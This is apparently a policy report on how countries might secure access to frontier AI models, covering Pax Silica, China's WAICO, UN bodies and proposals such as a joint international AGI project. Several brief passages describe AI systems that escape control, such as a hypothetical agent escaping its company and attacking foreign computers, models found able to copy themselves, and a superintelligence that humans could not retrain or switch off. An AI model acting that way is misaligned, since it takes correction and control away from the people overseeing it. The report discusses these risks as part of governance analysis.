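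Another project would speed up customs checks on AI equipment, starting in Panama. Exporters would attach a cryptographic record to each shipment, software would estimate the risk that the cargo was not what it seemed, and low-risk shipments would pass through faster. The State Department offered up to $50 million for this in August and gave applicants eight days to apply. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the public listing put the programme's total funding at $0, and could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the award. Faster customs would help a country waiting for chips it had already bought, but not one whose chips or models Washington had decided to withhold.

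Some members have offered the United States much more than a signature. In February 2026 the Emirati company G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where the American chips in its data centres were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that G42 presented it as a model for other members. The system could make American officials more willing to license chips, because they would worry less about smuggling. But the buyer would be giving the seller a guarantee without getting one in return.

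The UAE's relations with Washington probably matter more than its membership. The National (2026) reports that in June Helberg praised the country's "courage" and described an American–Emirati partnership on AI. A headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) links an easing of chip controls on the UAE to its support in the Iran conflict. Other members could not expect the same treatment just for signing the declaration.

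Membership can also be unpopular at home. The Philippines is considering a Pax Silica industrial hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, and tens of thousands of people have protested against it, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). The hub would require land and electricity, which are much more tangible than anything the declaration offers in return.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

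At the second Pax Silica summit, on June 25 and 26, 2026, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI. Governments could sign it without joining Pax Silica, as Bahrain did, but some accounts count all 35 signatories as members.

In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), the signatories support rules that encourage innovation, plan joint research on energy and minerals, and hope to make cross-border investment easier. They also intend to "expand access to AI compute" and to explore exporting AI systems together. The statement consists entirely of aims and intentions. It mentions both open and closed models but contains no promise to keep supplying either.

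The statement gave allied governments little protection. The June order was still in force when the governments met in Washington, and the Commerce Department's partial exemption, granted on the second day, covered only American organisations. Allied officials may have pressed for access in private, but neither document gave them a right to demand it.

### The draft letter on rival groups

In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling the 35 governments to choose between the American grouping and others. According to the draft, signing the Pax Silica Declaration "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official confirmed that the warning was being prepared. The Reuters story, carried by the Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, adds that the draft was undated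 and that the department refused to discuss it. As of early December, there seemed to be no report that the department had sent the letter.

The United States has a reason to want exclusive partners because it can share sensitive technology more freely with a government that has no close technical ties to China, and it hopes to deny China minerals and other resources. A country such as Japan might gladly accept exclusivity in exchange for guaranteed access. Under the draft, however, members would give up a possible second supplier and still have only the promise to "endeavor".

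The draft did not name China. Brookings points out that "duplicative initiatives" could therefore include a joint project among Europe, Japan and South Korea with no Chinese involvement. American officials might never apply the phrase that way, but the wording could still make cautious governments hesitate to invest in such a project.

Washington has since formed a smaller group. On November 15 the seven founders of Pax Silica, plus India, Qatar and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, emphasises the effort to stop unauthorised transfers of technology. Bureaucracy Times notes that the declaration does not specify how members will carry out their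 commitments. The EU, which joined Pax Silica in June, did not sign the declaration.

### What China offers

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the ten signatories an "exclusive small circle". China presents its own grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as the alternative. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The UN secretary-general attended. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

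WAICO has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica because its members are founding an international organisation by treaty, but it is at an earlier stage. It had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). At that point the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

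A binding treaty guarantees only what its members promise in it. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) summarises WAICO's aims as promoting cooperation and global governance, and keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. The summary mentions no right to models, chips or money. In June, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the organisation as a platform for cooperating on innovation and closing the digital divide.

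The more practical part of the offer is helping poorer countries learn to use AI. For a government whose main problems are unreliable electricity and too few trained staff, this could be more useful than a subscription to the best American model. How much help WAICO provides will depend on its budget and programmes, which it has barely begun to develop.

China's strongest offer is its open-weight models, which President Xi Jinping promoted when he launched WAICO. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes the Chinese case as a choice between open, inclusive development and American export controls. But anyone can download the weights, a Japanese company as easily as a Kazakh one, so the models benefit other countries without giving them a reason to join WAICO.

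Users can keep running a model they have downloaded, but they may not be able to get its successors. In August Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models. If it restricts the weights of new models, WAICO's members might hope for an exemption, but nothing in the ministry's summary entitles them to one.

### Belonging to both groups

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO by mid-August. Its minister for artificial intelligence signed the Chinese-led agreement in July, a month after the United States welcomed the country as Pax Silica's first member in Central Asia.

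Kazakhstan has minerals that both sides want. Membership of Pax Silica could bring its mines American customers and investment, and lead Chinese buyers to offer better terms. Through WAICO it may get training and help with Chinese models. It also gets a say in how a new organisation develops, which a country of its size would rarely have in Washington. Belonging to both has had few drawbacks so far because neither group requires much of its members.

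This position would be harder to maintain if the State Department sent its letter. Kazakhstan borders China and depends on it for much of its trade, so leaving WAICO could be expensive. Expelling Kazakhstan would also hurt the United States by pushing a source of critical minerals towards China. That may be one reason for the department to keep the threat vague, although there is no direct evidence of why it has not sent the letter.

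Belonging to both groups gives Kazakhstan two governments to turn to if one supplier cuts it off, but neither group guarantees supply. Kazakhstan could already have used Chinese open-weight models without signing anything.

### Talks that cross the divide

The United Nations is the only forum that includes nearly every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policies. The Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others, and scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026.

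The panel could give poorer countries an account of frontier AI that does not come from the companies selling it. Neither body can order a company to serve a customer or a government to license an export. The United States also opposes a larger role for them, and in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members, who were approved 117 to two. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the meetings of mid-2026 were evidence that the United States and China were moving further apart.

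The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk directly. Trump visited China from May 13 to 15, 2026, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the visit made their discussion of AI more pragmatic. In September the United States announced a regular channel for discussing AI with China and another for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The incident channel could help if, for example, an AI agent escaped a company's control and attacked foreign computers, because the company's government could explain that it had not ordered the attack.

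Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. In the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

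These talks could make everyone safer without making other countries' access to AI models more secure, and they might even reduce that access. If the two governments agreed to keep models with strong hacking abilities away from the public, a Brazilian or Indonesian company could lose both the American models and their Chinese alternatives. Other countries would have no vote on such an agreement, although it could limit what they could buy.

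### Coordination among middle powers

Some middle powers want to be present when such limits are set. Finland and Norway have published a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which has the support of the European Commission and backers from 29 countries, including Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. The call is for an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

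States would first have to agree on the thresholds and how to measure them, which is difficult. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) gives an example. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" because they could copy themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. Companies also set and revise their own thresholds. Anthropic, for example, rewrote one of its limits for biological and chemical weapons in May 2026.

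Terminology has also become a diplomatic problem. Washington has been urging its partners to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Bello objects that if every AI system is already called superintelligent, governments can no longer use the word to mark the point at which they should start checking systems more closely. In October the chair of the IMF's steering committee wrote of "advanced intelligence technologies" instead.

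Canada and the EU are trying to coordinate more closely. Bello wanted them to use their summit in Montreal to demand information about unreleased models that companies use internally. Each is a large enough market for companies to take the request seriously, and together they would be harder to ignore. With such information, a government could learn that a powerful new model was coming and have time to repair its software, but the information would not give it access to the model for those repairs.

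In October 2026 Chatham House argued that Britain should lead the middle powers on AI. Britain has one clear qualification, its experience in testing frontier models. UK AISI has more of this experience than most governments, and Britain was among the first countries allowed to evaluate Anthropic's Mythos. Britain could share its methods with partners that have no such institute, and perhaps negotiate for them to see the test results.

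Britain's closeness to Washington is also the main difficulty with a British-led group. Its access depends on American companies and the American government's tolerance, and it signed both Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration. If American officials thought the group duplicated existing ones, Britain would have more to lose than Canada, which does not belong to Pax Silica. Britain could reduce the risk by starting with shared testing, which Washington has little reason to oppose. Negotiating guaranteed use of the models for the whole group would be much harder, and Britain has not secured that guarantee even for itself.

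## Proposals to share frontier AI under common rules

No existing grouping guarantees its members access to frontier models. Researchers and AI executives have proposed arrangements that would go further, ranging from a right to be notified before access is cut off to a jointly owned AI company. Any such arrangement must give the leading state, currently the United States, a reason to agree. Other states need a way to check that it keeps its promises and a fallback if it stops. The leader will also share less if recipients can copy what they get.

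### Access in return for limits

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a guide for governing AI. Atoms for Peace, the bargain behind that agency, offered reactors in return for inspections, and *Chips for Peace* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) adapts that bargain to AI.

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, wants members to make three commitments. First, they would hold frontier developers in their territory to common safety standards. Second, the countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. Poorer members could choose what they received, such as cheap use of models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power or cash. Third, all members would keep advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and dangerous model weights away from non-members.

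An international body would write the standards, and each government would turn them into law. Its experts would inspect members, and members would also review one another, as countries already do under international rules against money laundering. Powerful states would add what their intelligence services found. A country that broke the rules could lose its supply of chips and models.

The United States would get safety rules that cover more of the world, and could make poor countries a better offer than China's. But the penalty would work much better against Kenya than against the United States, which designs most of the chips. O'Keefe wants procedures to restrain the more powerful members, but doesn't say what they should be. He also worries that a recipient could take shared chips or weights and then leave the agreement. The leader can avoid that by offering only hosted access, but then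 the recipient has nothing left if the leader withdraws.

In the chapter "IV. The Project" of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes two groups of countries. Close allies would build superintelligence together and promise not to use it against one another. Britain and the United States made a similar agreement about the atomic bomb in 1943. A wider group, including some dictatorships, would share the peaceful benefits and receive a promise that the alliance would not attack them with superintelligence. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on AI applications that could also have military uses. Aschenbrenner does not explain how the wider group could check that the alliance was keeping its promise or what it could do if the alliance broke it.

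In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly proposed that a coalition of democracies share AI's benefits with more and more countries in return for their support. In June 2026 he again called for a coalition, which would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) explains that he also wants governments to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that independent testers find too dangerous. If only the American government had that power, its allies could lose access to a model without any say in the tests.

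In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark thinks the coalition strategy is flawed even for American security. He fears that a race to build AI nobody can control would endanger the winner too, and offering to share the benefits afterwards would not reduce that danger.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

A country that supplies model weights doesn't keep the kind of control that a reactor supplier has, which can later stop supplying the fuel. The recipient can make as many copies of the weights as it likes at almost no cost, and needs only chips and electricity to run them.

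The line between civilian and military use is also much less clear for AI than for nuclear technology. Power stations usually run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs use about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. Hatz and a co-author point out that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent. The same model can help repair a hospital's software or attack it.

Governments built the first nuclear bombs, but private companies own the frontier models and most of the chips, and they want to sell to as many customers as possible. O'Keefe sees private ownership as partly an advantage, since governments may regulate companies more strictly than they would regulate themselves. His plan would become harder to enforce if governments started their own frontier projects, as Aschenbrenner expects.

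AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear system is essentially an export cartel, which depends on controlling an input that nobody else can get. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but people smuggle them, Chinese companies are learning to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. The article recommends building on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that many countries already have. Such standards could make AI safer, but they would not give anyone a right to a model.

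O'Keefe, who defends the nuclear comparison, concedes that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, but points out that nuclear inspections also took decades to develop. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements even while competing to sell reactors to developing countries. This example counters the claim that rivals can't make agreements, but it doesn't address the problem of copying.

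The comparison with nuclear controls works best for training. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can look for. Chip controls fail far more often than nuclear ones, and smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI compute by Epoch AI's middle estimate. But a failure also matters less, because an old AI model loses much of its military and commercial advantage once rivals have better ones, while an old atomic bomb still changes a country's position completely. The leader could therefore share older weights at a lower risk, though they would be more useful to a school than to a cyber defence agency. Aschenbrenner expects open models that are a couple of years old to help spread the benefits of AI.

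Hatz and her co-author suggest "if-then commitments", which limit dangerous abilities instead of hardware. Governments would agree in advance that a developer could continue until tests found a certain ability, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon, and would then have to add safeguards or stop. This approach does not need an AI equivalent of weapons-grade material, but it requires tests that all sides trust, and Chinese laboratories have already disagreed about whether the same models crossed a "red line".

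### Rights for allied customers

Woodward and Rogoyski propose a more modest arrangement, modelled on the assurances governments give one another about energy and weapons supplies. The United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, exempt some allied users and provide a remedy for those it cut off by mistake. Companies would add notice and transition periods to their contracts.

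If such rules had been in force in June 2026, American officials would have had to tell the British government what Amazon had found in Fable 5 before they acted. Britain's testers could have checked the finding, and its hospitals could have prepared to use another model. But a notice period is dangerous in a real emergency. If criminals can get a working cyberweapon from a model, they would have 30 days to use it before officials could act.

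Woodward and Rogoyski propose that cyber defenders keep their access even when a government cuts off the public. These defenders would include national cyber agencies, power grid operators and teams that respond to attacks in allied countries. Developers would need to check these users before a crisis, because Anthropic had only hours in June. The arrangement seems fairly practical, since it covers a few thousand organisations rather than every foreign user.

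The United States might agree to common rules because its companies lose sales if foreign customers expect to be cut off. It has also recognised the danger of being cut off itself. In a presidential memorandum of June 2026, it told its national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and to keep control of their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski note that they recommend the same measures to dependent states.

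Rasser's plan for mutual recognition of security reviews depends on an American review agency that treats every developer alike and is protected from pressure by industry and politicians. If Britain had a similar agency, each country could accept the other's test results instead of repeating the tests. Allies would then have their own evidence when a dispute began. But recognising test results would not guarantee access, because American officials could accept a British finding that a model was safe and still keep the model at home for military or commercial reasons.

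A rule of equal treatment, like the one in world trade, would cover that case by giving allied customers the same terms as Americans. It would need narrower exceptions for national security than the trade rules have. Customers would notice at once if their service stopped. They could check whether a company was quietly giving them a weaker version by regularly running the same tasks through American and foreign accounts and comparing the results.

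The only thing these rights would give foreigners to copy is model outputs, which distillers already collect. The rights would also give allies little protection if the United States withdrew, because a foreign court could award damages but could not make an American company restore a service that the US government had banned. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore also want governments to store open weights in their own countries. They estimate that running these models for essential services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

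### Building frontier AI together

Several proposals would give other countries a share in the developer itself. They often use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all economically useful work at least as well as people.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the history of communications satellites. The United States could have built a satellite system alone in the 1960s, but it wanted a success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to keep AT&T, its largest telephone company, from gaining a monopoly and serving mainly rich countries. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries. Members paid for the satellites and received communications service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical data.

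The United States began with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat and could not fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, this fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. New agreements capped the American share at 40% from 1973. By then Intelsat covered the whole world, and its members privatised it in 2001.

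Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty for such a project, though its author describes the draft as a work in progress. The nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

| Shareholders | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
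| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23% |

The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the AI. Members would agree not to train models elsewhere with more than 10^27 operations without the project's permission. The United States could decide most questions alone, but major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

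The second condition, the requirement for six founders, matters because the United States could otherwise reach two-thirds alone. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. The draft treaty leaves out this condition, so the allies would need to insist on it.

Physical controls would support the votes. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder would have a switch that could disable the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six would be needed to unlock them. This protects a stored model better than a running one, because chips have to work with the unlocked weights, and a government that controls the building might be able to copy those weights unless the hardware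 prevents it.

The United States would get other countries' money and researchers, and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. Forethought points out that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, which gives them more bargaining power than they had in 1964.

But in the 1960s people expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States accepted a later renegotiation in exchange for control over the early decisions. If AI makes the lead grow, the United States has less reason to agree to renegotiate later. The draft treaty postpones the permanent terms until as late as 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first. By then the allies might no longer have anything the United States needs.

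Sharing the work also creates more opportunities for theft. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that it would be hard or impossible for a multinational project to stop the technology from spreading. Forethought hopes that limiting full technical access to a few founding members would reduce the problem.

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China jointly support the world's best AI laboratory. This could remove much of the reason to race, but only if each country could be sure that the other was not secretly running a better one.

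### Sharing the money or the use of AI

A country can benefit from AI without owning any of it. In 2020 O'Keefe and others at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University, proposed a "windfall clause", in which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits they later made. Forethought's draft treaty builds a similar idea into the ownership of its project. Half of the 10% for countries in good standing would be split equally among them, and the other half would be divided according to population.

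If the project made $1 trillion a year, the 10% would come to $100 billion, or about $12 for each person in the world. Kenya, with roughly 56 million people, would get about $600 million. That would pay for a lot of vaccines but would not make up for losing an export industry.

A developer can also spend all its revenue on new chips and report no profit for years. A share of revenue would be harder to avoid than a share of profit. A fixed amount of computing time would be harder to avoid too, because the recipient would notice immediately if it didn't arrive. Computing time would also be more helpful than cash to a country that already had good uses for AI, especially when chips were scarce.

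The leader can be more generous with money and computing time, because neither gives the recipient a model to copy. But it has less reason to be generous to poor countries, which can do little to it if it refuses. It might still pay them not to side with China, steal models or start unsafe projects. Under Forethought's draft, a country that steals models or starts an unsafe project loses its payments.

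If the payments stopped, a recipient would keep whatever it had bought with them, so a government that had spent the money on power stations would be better off than one that had spent it on salaries.

### Making the leader's promises believable

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. Their work is mainly about preventing war, but an ally promised access to AI would also need a reason to believe the promise. They describe two difficulties in making such promises credible.

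A promise by the United States to respect other countries might not hold, for two reasons. First, penalties for breaking it may stop working as the country grows more powerful. A fine of $100 billion might deter the United States today but mean little if AI had made its economy 100 times larger. Second, a president who sincerely makes the promise may later lose an election, or may come to want different things once dominance is within reach.

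A large sacrifice today does little to prove good intentions, because a state that planned to dominate others would gain even more from avoiding a war in the meantime and so would be willing to make the same sacrifice. A deposit that the leader loses only if it breaks its word is more promising. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked someone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But a fixed number of chips would matter less as the United States built more, and the United States might take them back by force. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow over time.

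Another proposal is to write respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. Developers would train their models to follow the rule, so a model would refuse to help plan an attack on another country's independence. The United States has already promised in the United Nations Charter to respect sovereignty, so the text itself should not be controversial.

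Checking compliance would be very difficult. A rival would have to confirm that the known models followed the rule and that there were no secret models without it. Anyone with the weights could cheaply retrain a model to ignore the rule. Even a model that followed it might invent a material or sensor that the armed forces later used in an attack, or help build a successor without the rule.

Laws can help when governments change, because a new president has to get them repealed or openly break them. Congress could require its consent before a first strike, or close the exceptions that let presidents limit or delay what they tell its intelligence committees about covert operations. Patell and Guest warn that the wording of such laws matters. One earlier bill applied only to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a short attack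 by machines.

These measures can prevent a war without being perfect. In the earlier bargaining example, a rival attacks if it sees more than a 26% chance of losing everything. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and a 70% chance that the United States would then use that advantage. The combined chance is 28%, so the rival attacks. If better laws and inspections lower the second figure to 60%, the combined chance falls to 24% and the rival does not attack.

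Forethought wants middle powers to demand a stronger guarantee, a superintelligence that would refuse to overpower them even if its owners ordered it to. It could also be required to keep giving them equal access to frontier AI. These rules would be truly binding only if Americans could not retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one. Americans would be permanently handing military power to an AI, which Forethought admits might seem insane to them. If the AI had some other flaw, nobody could correct it. A weaker rule that people can change is therefore safer, although it protects other countries less.

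### An agreement not to build superintelligence

If no promise about superintelligence is believable, countries could agree that nobody should build it for now. Forethought wants middle powers to demand a pause if they see the United States heading for total dominance. They could support the demand by restricting access to chipmaking equipment or to their markets.

The United States would give up more than anyone else, since its lead would disappear once Chinese developers reached the agreed level. It might still agree if it feared losing control of the technology or expected a rival to attack its data centres. Forethought doubts that it would agree if the risk of losing control looked low.

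Inspectors would probably start with chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger would need about a year to perform 10^27 operations, and a run of that size would be hard to hide. But the computing needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year, so after two years a developer could get the same result at Horinger in about 40 days, with a ninth of the computing. The limit on computing would have to keep falling, which would bring more ordinary data centres under inspection.

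AI Frontiers has also published a proposal for the United States and China to give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies instead of waiting for cheat-proof technology. Auditors could talk to staff and read research plans, which would reveal much more than counting chips. They might still miss a secret government project.

If frontier development were halted, no country would produce a new model for others to copy. If the leading country then withdrew from the agreement, it would resume from roughly the level the others had reached, though with more chips. Inspections might give the other countries some warning. But a halt would not determine who could use existing models, so states that depend on other countries' models would still need rights of access.

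### When the leader no longer needs its ally

An ally could host a tenth of the leader's AI computing power in return for a promise that the ally's companies can buy any model the leader sells at home. If the leader broke the promise, the ally would switch off the data centres.

At first this is a serious threat. If the leader's computing power grows 2.5 times a year, close to the recent growth in chip sales, it needs about 42 days to replace a tenth of it. If the ally's data centres stay the same size, after three years they provide only 0.64% of the total, and the leader can replace them in less than three days. The general formula is

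recovery time in years = −ln(1 − h) / ln g,

where h is the share the ally hosts and g is the yearly growth factor. To keep its threat at 42 days, the ally must keep hosting a tenth of a total that grows 2.5 times a year.

If the leader's AI could also design chips, run factories and defend its networks without foreign help, the leader would no longer need the ally's equipment, customers or diplomatic support, and might decide to keep its best models for itself.

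| What the ally had agreed | What it has after the leader breaks the deal |
|---|---|
| Equal access | A legal claim that the leader can ignore |
| Notice before a cut-off | Time to change models, if the leader still gives notice |
| Data centres on its territory | Chips, but probably not usable weights |
| A share in a joint developer | A veto over the joint models, until the leader trains its own |
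| A share of the profits | Whatever it has already received |
| Sovereignty rules in the models | Some protection from attack, until the leader retrains them |
| A halt to superintelligence | The leader never reaches this point, if the halt holds |

Forethought, which credits the AI Futures Project with the idea, suggests kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. This threat could still work however rich the United States became, because a few data centres could remain essential. But the United States could remove the switches or build data centres without them. It might also doubt that an ally would attack a much stronger country over a commercial service.

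An ally would do better to ask early for things it can keep than to rely only on a promise of future access. It could ask to own some of the chips it hosts and to receive the weights of the leader's year-old models every year. This would be risky for the leader, because the ally could copy the weights or thieves could steal them, and the leader might insist on excluding models with strong hacking abilities. But if the leader broke the deal, the ally would still have a model no more than about two years old and the chips to run it.
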